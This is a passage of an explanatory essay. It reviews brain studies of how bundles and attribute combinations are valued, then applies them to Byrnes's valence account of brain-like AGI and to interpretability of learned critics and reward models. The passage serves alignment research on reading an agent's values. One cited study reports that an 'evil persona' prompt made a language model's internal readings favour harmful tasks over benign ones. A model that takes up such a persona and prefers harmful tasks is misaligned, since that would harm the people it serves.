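60·w_fat + 60·w_carb,

which is exactly halfway between them, so it can't be worth more than both.

However, diminishing returns within each nutrient could produce the same result without any interaction. If value grows with the square root of the calories from each nutrient, the single-nutrient foods are worth √120, or about 11, while the mixed food is worth √60 + √60, or about 15.5. The finding is good evidence against a linear sum of nutrients, but it doesn't show that the brain responds specially to the combination. Suzuki and colleagues predicted bids from linear sums of nutrients, and such models would tend to underestimate bids for foods like doughnuts that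 are rich in both nutrients.

### When a sum is good enough

How much these failures matter depends on the options being compared. Under the divisive model, a bundle's value always rises with the sum of its parts, so adding the single bids ranks two bundles correctly even though it overprices both. But it can mislead someone comparing a bundle with something else. Adding the bids makes a $4 item and a $6 item together look better than $9 in cash, but the fitted line values the pair at only $8.13.

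The ranking can also fail across different kinds of bundle. Two $5 foods come out at $8.62, more than the $7.85 predicted for two $5.50 consumer goods.

Adding attribute values works best over a narrow range, where the value curve is almost straight, and when one attribute doesn't change how another affects overall value. Taste and health in ordinary snacks may often meet both conditions, which would help explain why weighted sums predict those choices fairly well. The sum becomes unreliable with large quantities, near-duplicates and parts that people normally use together, and it is useless when the combination itself determines the value, as with the sauces.

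### A value signal that changes scale

After bidding, the participants were scanned while they chose between a sum of money and either a single item or a bundle. Each person made more than 900 of these choices over the three days. The sum was the person's median bid for single items on item trials and their median bid for bundles on bundle trials. This kept people from always taking the goods or always taking the money.

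The same regions seemed to encode the value of both items and bundles. Activity toward the front of vmPFC rose with the bid across item and bundle trials, and no region's response to value differed significantly between the two. In several lateral and upper prefrontal areas, a decoder trained on items could predict the values of bundles, and vice versa. In vmPFC and OFC, only decoding from items to bundles was significant, so the evidence for a shared code is weaker there.

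Successful transfer does not mean that $6 looks the same in both cases. Cross and colleagues scored their decoders by the correlation between predicted and actual values, and doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. They therefore tested the scale separately, by comparing the bid in dollars with a normalized value:

normalized value = (bid − average bid) / standard deviation of bids

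The normalization used a separate average and standard deviation for items and for bundles. vmPFC activity followed the normalized value more closely than it followed either the dollar bid or the bid minus the money on offer, so a simple comparison with the money doesn't explain the result.

The average bids for foods show roughly how this normalization affects the signal. Bids averaged $3.34 for single foods (standard deviation $3.30) and $5.96 for pairs (standard deviation $4.44). A $6 single food therefore has a normalized value of 0.81, while a $6 pair has a normalized value of 0.01. Conversely, a normalized value of 0.5 corresponds to $4.99 for a single food and $8.18 for a pair. Someone who decodes 0.5 from vmPFC cannot convert it into dollars without knowing whether the trial showed a single food or a pair and how the other options were valued.

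Rescaling can also make addition seem to fail when it holds. Suppose two $2 foods are worth $4 together. Each food has a normalized value of −0.406, so the two add up to −0.81, but the pair's normalized value is −0.44.

Brains have a good reason to rescale. Neurons can fire only so fast, and the same cells may have to help with choosing a sandwich and choosing a house. If they used one fixed scale for both, the difference between two sandwiches would barely register. Cross and colleagues consider two ways of adjusting the scale. In *range normalization*, the brain divides values by the range on offer, which is wider for bundles. In divisive normalization, the signal is

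(v1 + v2) / (σ + v1 + v2),

and the change in the signal for each extra dollar is

σ / (σ + v1 + v2)².

If σ is 10, this is 10/225, or 0.044, for a $5 item alone, and 10/400, or 0.025, when another $5 item accompanies it.

Both mechanisms predict a weaker response per dollar on bundle trials. Analyses of activity patterns showed this weaker response in vmPFC, medial OFC and an area higher on the inner wall of the frontal lobe. The experiment could not distinguish between the two mechanisms. But item and bundle trials came in random order, so the scale must have changed from one trial to the next rather than drifting slowly.

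The vmPFC may instead have been tracking how confident people were that they preferred the item to the money. If people are less certain what a bundle is worth, each extra dollar will increase their confidence by less, which would look like rescaling.

Rescaling also complicates the ratio test, in which a value signal's sensitivities to taste and health must match their weights in choice. Cross and colleagues cite behavioral evidence that people rescale each attribute relative to the alternatives before combining them. If a menu contains foods with very different tastes but similar healthiness, the brain may respond less to each point of taste. A sensitivity measured with that menu would be a poor guide to how much the person cares about taste when choosing from another menu.

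### Valuing combinations after brain damage

If vmPFC adds up the values of attributes, people with damage there should have trouble combining those values. In 2019, Pelletier and Fellows tested this with fribbles, invented objects with a body and four appendages, each of which comes in three forms. They compared 12 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes vmPFC and OFC, to 12 people who had frontal damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people of similar age and education.

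Everyone learned what fribbles were worth by watching mock auctions. In the elemental condition, they learned the price of one appendage at a time, with the rest of the fribble faded out. They then chose between whole fribbles, many of which differed in two valuable appendages. In the configural condition, the price depended on a particular pairing of appendages, as with the sauces. Before choosing, people had to pick the more valuable option in at least 11 of 12 tests for every pair they had studied.

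In every group, people were more likely to choose the better fribble when the difference in value was larger. The researchers measured this effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of choosing a fribble grow with each step in its relative value. In the configural condition, the odds ratio for people with ventromedial damage was 0.58 times that of healthy people (95% interval 0.39 to 0.84). Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe had no detectable effect. When elemental fribbles differed in both appendages, the odds ratio for people with ventromedial damage was 0.93 times that of healthy people (0.64 to 1.37).

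The damaged group could also tell similar fribbles apart and remember the price of an appendage after ten minutes, so poor vision or a general memory problem is unlikely to explain the results. Taken at face value, the results show that these people could add the values of individual appendages but could not value combinations of them.

The contrast between the two conditions is less secure than it looks, because a direct test using accuracy was not significant (p = 0.11). Everyone also did the configural condition first. And 11 of the 12 people had damage on only one side of the brain, so the other side may have partly compensated.

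Choosing between elemental fribbles also doesn't require working out the total value of each, because people can compare them one appendage at a time. The results therefore leave open whether people with this damage can still work out a total. Asking people to bid on one fribble at a time would have prevented these comparisons.

A 2006 experiment by Fellows suggests that ventromedial damage changes how people compare options with several attributes. She asked 13 people with ventromedial damage, 11 with other frontal damage and 21 healthy people to choose an apartment from a board that hid details such as rent and noise level until they looked at them. Healthy people and those with other frontal damage mostly compared several apartments on one attribute before moving to the next. People with ventromedial damage tended to look through one apartment at a time. If the region adds up the value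 of each option, one might expect damage to have the opposite effect, because looking through one apartment at a time suits adding up its value. But the order in which people look up information does not show how they use it.

Other studies suggest that ventromedial damage affects some attributes more than others. According to Vaidya and Fellows, people with this damage gave less weight than others to how competent a political candidate looked, but about as much weight to attractiveness. When judging paintings, they gave less weight to emotion but not to visual balance. If the region added all the attributes together, damage should weaken the influence of every one. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that the affected attributes may themselves require combining information, since judging the emotion in a painting can mean considering the characters' expressions together with what is happening in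 the scene.

The impairment from ventromedial damage also does not seem to worsen when there are more attributes to combine. In a 2018 study by Bowren and colleagues, such damage impaired choices between potential spouses but not between houses, and the number of attributes did not affect how consistently people chose.

### Scanning the same two tasks

Healthy people show a similar contrast in the scanner. For *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues scanned 42 people who had learned the prices of six elemental and six configural fribbles, two sets with the same total value. The researchers told people to add the two prices for an elemental fribble, and paid them more for bids closer to the correct value. Bids were off by an average of 2.18 shekels for elemental fribbles and 2.55 for configural ones, but the difference was not quite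 significant.

vmPFC activity rose with the value of configural fribbles but not elemental ones, and the difference was significant. However, the researchers had predicted in advance that this signal would appear when people first saw the fribble. It appeared only when they entered their bids, about six seconds later on average.

The strength of the result also depends on the analysis. In the 2020 preprint, *The value of the whole or the sum of the parts*, the difference between the conditions appeared only at a looser statistical threshold. The preprint's analysis adjusted for how accurate each bid was, but the published analysis did not. The published paper reports that this adjustment did not substantially change its results, but the two versions suggest that the experiment could barely detect the difference.

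Perirhinal cortex, an area deep in the temporal lobe that helps people recognize complex objects, was also more sensitive to value for configural fribbles. This difference appeared while people were looking at the fribble, before the vmPFC signal appeared. The difference between conditions was significant, but the response to value was not significant in either condition alone.

Eye movements are firmer evidence that people did something different in the two conditions. People looked back and forth between the two valuable appendages more often when value depended on the combination, and looked at each appendage for longer when they had to add the two values. Both differences also appeared in a separate group tested outside the scanner, where 30 of 33 people had usable eye-tracking data.

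The missing signal for elemental fribbles is weak evidence that vmPFC plays no part in adding attribute values. Pelletier and colleagues note that an earlier study found elemental values in vmPFC using patterns of activity, but not using average activity, the measure they used. Their elemental task was also close to mental arithmetic. Remembering that a tail costs 20 shekels and a horn 30, then adding them, may have little in common with weighing the taste of chocolate against its effect on health.

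Together, the two studies suggest that vmPFC is more likely to be needed for valuing combinations than for adding prices people learned separately. They don't show that people can trade one attribute against another without it. Vaidya and Fellows leave open whether the region computes the value of an interaction or builds an overall picture of the option from which its value follows. They also cite imaging work that implicates both medial frontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, in judging new combinations of familiar ingredients.

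This suggests another reading of the vmPFC signals in the snack experiments. Pelletier and colleagues argue that people probably judge everyday objects partly by their attributes and partly as wholes, and that vmPFC may respond to judgments of the whole. A woman might value a chocolate bar by remembering what eating one is like, without valuing its taste or healthiness separately. Her ratings of taste and health would still predict her bids, and vmPFC activity would still follow both, because she also rates the bars she remembers enjoying as tasty. The weighted sum would then describe her choices and the signal well, even though her brain had never computed a sum.

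## Decomposing valence in a brain-like AGI

If a woman values a chocolate bar as a whole, her brain may have no separate taste and health terms to read out. Anyone trying to learn a brain-like AGI's goals by examining its learned critic could face the same problem. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of such systems, thinks the critic in the human brain does compute something close to a sum, but its terms are the concepts in a thought rather than the attributes of a food.

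### Thoughts and their valence

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes proposes that one part of the brain generates thoughts and another part gives each thought a valence. A thought is everything a person has in mind at that moment, including what she sees, plans, remembers and pays attention to. If the thought "I could open the window" has positive valence, it stays and she may get up. If the valence is negative, her brain drops the thought and produces another, partly at random.

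Valence differs from pleasure. A woman who feels cold may find walking upstairs unpleasant but do it anyway, because the thought "I'm getting a sweater" includes the warmth she expects.

Byrnes also distinguishes the *valence guess*, which comes from a learned critic, from the *actual valence*, which comes from innate circuits and determines whether the thought stays. Usually the innate circuits have no evidence of their own, so the actual valence equals the guess. When they do have evidence, such as pain or the taste of food during hunger, they can override the guess. On the stairs, the woman keeps walking because of the guess. Once the sweater is on, its warmth triggers an override, which trains the critic to produce a positive guess the next time she thinks of fetching a sweater.

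### A sum over the pieces of a thought

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposes that valence is roughly linear over the pieces of a thought. If someone imagines a teddy bear on her bed, the valence depends on how she feels about that teddy bear, teddy bears in general, things on her bed and fuzzy things. How much each piece counts depends on what she is paying attention to. One way to write this is

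guess = b + w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ...

Here each c is how active a concept is in the thought, each w is that concept's learned weight, and b is a baseline. Byrnes gives no equation and describes the weights themselves as depending on attention. In this version, attention changes the activations, and only learning changes the weights. This is an interpretation, but a natural one if the weights are synaptic strengths.

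Byrnes also describes valence as a kind of weighted average, which would behave differently from a sum. If a delightful concept has a weight of 4, adding an equally active, mildly pleasant concept with a weight of 2 would raise the sum to 6 but lower the average to 3.

Byrnes himself raises an obvious counterexample. Someone who hates Hamas may like the thought "I will fight against Hamas", and the more she hates Hamas, the more she may like the thought. But the thought has to activate her concept of Hamas, which has a negative weight, so stronger hatred should lower the sum. Phrases such as "X is false" or "X is about to end" produce many more cases. He answers that the thought contains a different concept, Hamas as the target of her righteous indignation, and that this concept has a positive weight.

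A reader objected that this answer picks the concepts after the fact. Byrnes had given no reason to expect that a suitable set would always exist, and the reader asked how a privileged set could arise in a particular person. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately not justified the claim, so skepticism was fair. He said little else in the series depended on it, and he expected a weaker version, in which valence is approximately linear in some circumstances, to be enough. He preferred not to help work out how the cortex represents concepts, because he would rather that knowledge came later.

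In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote his explanation of the counterexamples. He now applies the linear claim to the valence guess, and says the actual valence can differ from the guess when an innate drive overrides it. An innate social drive could, in his view, explain why someone enjoys the thought of an enemy's defeat. He suggests a different explanation for "I'm gonna avoid traffic", which is that a person who thinks this is mostly imagining clear roads. He says he has neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons for believing the guess is linear, but he does not give them in the post, and he is unsure of some details.

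The revision narrows the claim, but much of the objection still applies, because an unobserved override can explain away a failure of the sum as easily as a new concept can. Overrides also train the guess, and the post leaves open whether the guess improves enough for the corrections to fade. Suppose a football fan gives a valence of +1 to her team winning or its rival losing, and −1 to her team losing or the rival winning. If her critic has only the concepts "my team", "the rival", "winning" and "losing", the best possible sum is 0 for all four thoughts, as in the example of sauces and snacks. The guess would never improve, and an innate drive would have to correct it every time. If her brain also has a concept for "the rival losing", the guess can learn its value, and the corrections should fade. This prediction is an inference from Byrnes's account, not one he makes himself.

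Allowing unlimited new concepts would make the linear claim untestable. Pairing 20 people with 20 events that could happen to them gives 400 thoughts. If the people and events are separate concepts, the sum has 40 weights, which a researcher can estimate from some of the thoughts and test on the rest. If every pairing has its own concept, the sum has 400 weights and can fit any valences.

### Two ways of thinking about the gym

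Byrnes gives the example of a person with mixed feelings about going to the gym. She likes the thought of going when she sees it as keeping her New Year's resolution, but not when she thinks about how loud, cold and smelly the gym is. Each thought about going to the gym therefore has its own valence, rather than the activity itself having one.

The table shows how this could happen without any change in her weights. All the numbers are invented, and the baseline is 0.

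| Concept | Weight | Activation, thinking of the resolution | Contribution | Activation, thinking of the conditions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a resolution | +2.0 | 0.9 | +1.80 | 0.1 | +0.20 |
| Going to the gym | +0.2 | 1.0 | +0.20 | 1.0 | +0.20 |
| Noise | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| Cold | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.8 | −0.80 |
| Smell | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.8 | −1.20 |
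| **Valence guess** | | | **+1.67** | | **−2.32** |

This bears on whether self-control changes the weights or the attribute signals. In the table, only the signals change. But a researcher who saw only her decisions would find that smell had eight times as much influence in the second case, and might conclude that she had come to care more about smell. Tusche and Hutcherson found that goals changed how lateral prefrontal cortex coded taste and health, which fits a change in the signals, but they found no such change in vmPFC.

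An engineer with access to an artificial critic could compare its stored weights before and after an instruction. If the weights were identical, the whole change in valence would have to come from the activations. Here the guess falls by 3.99, of which 1.60 comes from the resolution, 1.05 from the smell, 0.70 from the cold and 0.64 from the noise.

An engineer who knew the weights still could not predict whether an agent will go to the gym, because that depends on which thoughts the agent generates. The engineer would need to examine the thoughts that come up while the agent is planning, not just one description of the plan.

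Language models are a real case in which activations change while weights stay fixed. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time, and used its choices to give each task a utility score. They fitted a linear formula to predict these scores from the model's activations. For tasks left out of the fit, the predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.87, or 0.83 when they left out whole topics.

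Prompts such as "you adore cheese" shifted the formula's readings for related tasks, and these shifts correlated closely with changes in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). Telling the model to adopt an evil persona reversed the sign of the average difference in readings between harmful and benign tasks, from −4.52 to +1.15. This reversal must have come through the activations, because a prompt changes neither the network's parameters nor the researchers' formula. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to a separate model that only encodes text, and the difference did not reverse.

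The formula gives one total and does not split it into the contributions of concepts. Gilg and colleagues fitted the formula themselves, so the model might not compute that total. But the formula does capture something that can control the model's choices. When they added the formula's weights to the model's activity for one task and subtracted them for the other, the chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs cut it to about 1%, and using a random direction instead had no effect.

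### What an engineer can see

No brain-like AGI exists to experiment on, but the brain research suggests a procedure for examining a learned critic. An engineer would choose a set of concepts, measure how much each one contributes to the valence guess, and check whether the contributions add up to it. She would then vary what the agent attends to, try new combinations of concepts, and look for overrides and changes of scale. This procedure is an inference from neuroscience methods, and Byrnes does not propose it in this form.

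She would have far better access than a neuroscientist with a scanner. She could record every unit of an artificial agent at every step, read its stored weights, and log the valence guess separately from the actual valence. She could also restart the agent from exactly the same state with one thing changed.

Restarting a model also lets researchers measure how accurate a guess is. They can't check a person's expectations this way, because they can't rerun her experience. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) stopped a language model's answer at the end of each paragraph and generated several continuations. The average reward of these continuations estimated the value of the answer so far, and a sharp rise or fall in this estimate between paragraphs showed that something had gone unexpectedly well or badly. The paper then trained a probe to predict these changes from the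 model's internal activity.

Byrnes has suggested another way to split valence, with a separate critic for each innate drive. If an agent's reward is the sum of a curiosity reward and a helpfulness reward, then for any fixed way of behaving,

V = V_curiosity + V_helpfulness,

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This would show whether a plan appeals to the agent because of curiosity or helpfulness, even if nobody understands the plan. It would not show which part of the plan is responsible. It also works only if the engineers make the rewards add up, so it gives no support to the idea that the brain adds up concepts.

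### Choosing and naming the concepts

Taste and health appear in the brain research because experimenters chose them, so they may not be the attributes the brain uses. Similarly, if an engineer chooses "honesty" and "obedience", the critic may represent neither.

Part of this choice can be automated. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) selects concepts that distinguish states in which actions have different consequences. In one example, an agent moves around a ring of four numbered places, and only places 1 and 3 give a reward. An agent that knows only whether its place is even can stay at the odd places and leave the even ones, which earns 9.5. An agent that knows only whether the number is divisible by 3 earns 9.1, because it has to treat places 1, 2 and 4 alike, although it should stay at 1 and leave the other two.

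In tests, their method recovered the sets of concepts people had chosen by hand, and the resulting agents did as well or better. However, the method picks from a list that people or a language model must supply. The concepts it finds are also meant for training a new, interpretable agent, and they may differ from those an existing critic uses.

A *sparse autoencoder* avoids the need for a list. This is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built this way, which scores a chatbot's answers according to how much people would like them. Unlike a critic, a reward model doesn't predict an agent's future reward, but it also turns a complicated internal state into one number. This model's score is exactly the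 sum of each feature's activation times its weight, the same form as the equation for the valence guess. The largest version scored higher on a standard test than the conventional reward models it was compared with, so a readable sum need not reduce accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name each feature after reading texts that activated it. They print three of the texts for the feature it named "ethical considerations". One is a warning about sensitive information, another is a proposal to discuss equality and respect, and the third is only an invitation to ask more questions. The feature may respond partly to polite, customer-service language. If so, its positive weight is weak evidence that the model assigns value to ethics.

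Byrnes faces this problem in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, where he considers giving an AGI's concept of "human flourishing" a high valence. He asks how anyone would know that the activity they found represents human flourishing rather than a person saying the words "human flourishing". An engineer could test this by showing the agent people flourishing in silence and miserable people saying the words. This would separate flourishing from the words, just as researchers separate taste from healthiness by choosing foods in which the two are nearly uncorrelated.

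### Checking the sum

If the contributions do not add up to the valence guess, the engineer has missed something, possibly a concept that nobody has named. Similarly, an estimated weight on taste could include an effect of familiarity. Sparse autoencoders always leave some of the activity unexplained. *IR³* (2026) uses one to break a reconstructed reward function into an additive scorecard, and trains it to make especially small errors in the direction that determines the reward.

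A critic can pass the check even if its units mean nothing to a person. Many critics compute their output as a weighted sum of their last layer, so the contributions from that layer always add up to the output.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, shows that an exact sum can be very misleading. He split the scores of two reward models into contributions from their internal components, then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured how far the score changed. Components with large contributions did not tend to have large effects. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one case, the last component contributed the most, 5.60 points, but swapping it made almost no difference. Swapping one in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

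The first layer's effect makes sense, since everything after it depends on it. Nadaf suggests that swapping late components has little effect because parallel paths compensate, but almost nothing comes after the last component that could compensate for it. A simpler explanation may be that the last component contributes about equally to both answers. The comparison used only three pairs of answers per model, and its components were parts of layers rather than concepts. Still, it is a good reason to change a concept and observe the effect before concluding that the concept's contribution drives the valence.

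Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, and the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose while other scores barely changed. Some of this precision follows from the design, because changing a weight cannot affect an answer in which the feature is inactive. Still, the result suggests that the feature is rarely active where it should not be.

An engineer who can accurately read a concept in other networks may still edit the wrong thing when trying to change it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment in language models with the best direction for changing it. The two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

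### Trying new combinations

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran the most direct recent test of how a learned critic combines the parts of a situation. They trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and small rewards or penalties when its health changes. The researchers then took saved game states, changed one or two things in each, and recorded the critic's new estimate of future reward.

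The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the states tested, the critic's estimate was higher with both a diamond and a pickaxe present than with only one or neither. An additive critic could produce the same order, so this result doesn't establish an interaction. If a diamond always added 2 to the estimate and a pickaxe always added 1, the state with both would still have the highest estimate. A test of additivity would check whether a diamond adds the same amount with and without a pickaxe.

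Other results make the additive explanation less likely. Giving the agent a larger inventory from later in the game usually lowered the estimate, probably because an agent with many tools has already collected most of the rewards. If a pickaxe lowers the estimate by itself, addition cannot explain why the state with both comes first.

The experiment with water is better evidence of an interaction. Naderi and colleagues measured how much nearby water added to the estimate when the agent's health and internal water level were each high or low. In 82% of states, nearby water added value, and it added the most when both levels were low. The figure for food was 83%. If the critic just added "water nearby" to the other parts of the state, water would add the same amount in all four conditions. If the conditions differed only by random noise, water would add the most in any one of them about a quarter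 of the time.

A defender of the linear model could reply that the critic has a concept for "water nearby while thirsty". That may be true, and an engineer could look for units that respond to this combination. But she should settle on her concepts before testing new combinations. Otherwise she can explain away any failure of the linear model by adding another concept, which was the reader's complaint about Byrnes's account.

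### Overrides and changes of scale

Byrnes's revised account makes a prediction that an engineer could test more easily than a neuroscientist. The sum of the concepts' valences should match the valence guess for every thought, and should differ from the actual valence only when an innate drive overrides the guess. Overrides are easy to find if the agent logs the guess and the actual valence separately. If the sum didn't match the guess, that would count against the account, at least for that set of concepts.

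Scale is harder to check. Cross and colleagues found that vmPFC activity tracked the value of an item or bundle relative to others of its kind, and an artificial critic might rescale its output too. Even two critics trained for similar purposes can use very different scales. In Nadaf's tests, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 points for one reward model and from 0.02 to 0.10 for the other, so a contribution of 0.05 would be trivial in the first and large in the second.

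One solution would be to add the same small reward, such as a coin, to every situation and measure how much the guess rises. This would also help separate rescaling from an interaction. If thirst doubles the contribution of water, coins and everything else, the scale has probably changed, but if it doubles only the contribution of water, thirst and water interact.

### Is the value signal in the critic?

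Even if this procedure worked on an artificial critic, we might learn little from the studies of OFC and vmPFC about whether a brain-like critic adds up its inputs. Byrnes places the learned guess in the striatum, below the cortex, and the final signal in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He assigns the cortex, which includes OFC and vmPFC, to the system that generates thoughts. If he is right, the value signals in those regions could be part of the critic's input rather than its output.

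They could also be imagined valence. Byrnes argues that the thought generator receives a copy of the valence signal and learns to predict it, as it does sights and sounds. A person can therefore imagine being furious while feeling only mildly annoyed. Similarly, vmPFC activity during a food choice might represent how appealing the food would be in an imagined situation, which may differ from the valence of the person's current thought. The lateral habenula, where neurons came closer to a full sum, may be closer to the actual valence signal because it influences dopamine neurons. Both suggestions are speculative, because none of the food experiments tested Byrnes's account.

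Many artificial agents have the opposite arrangement, with a critic that is easy to find but does not choose the actions. In the Crafter agent, the critic helps train a separate policy, which chooses what to do. The critic and policy can still be closely related. The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, although losing health did. The critic's estimate of future reward was negative just before 72% of these deaths but not the rest, so the estimate alone does not explain the behavior. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for dying, the agent stopped ending games this way. In Byrnes's account, valence controls action more directly, because a thought with negative valence is discarded before it can lead to action.

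Finally, an agent might choose without computing a total value for each option. Perkins and Rich found OFC neurons that compared the same attribute across two drinks instead of adding up each drink's attributes. This would not contradict Byrnes's account, which requires one valence per thought, not per drink. If the thought is "the left drink is sweeter", however, an engineer who split its valence would learn what the difference in sweetness was worth, but not the total value of either drink. The thought generator might also finish the comparison before the critic evaluates anything. The critic would then receive only the winning option, and the contributions to that option's valence would not show why the other one lost.
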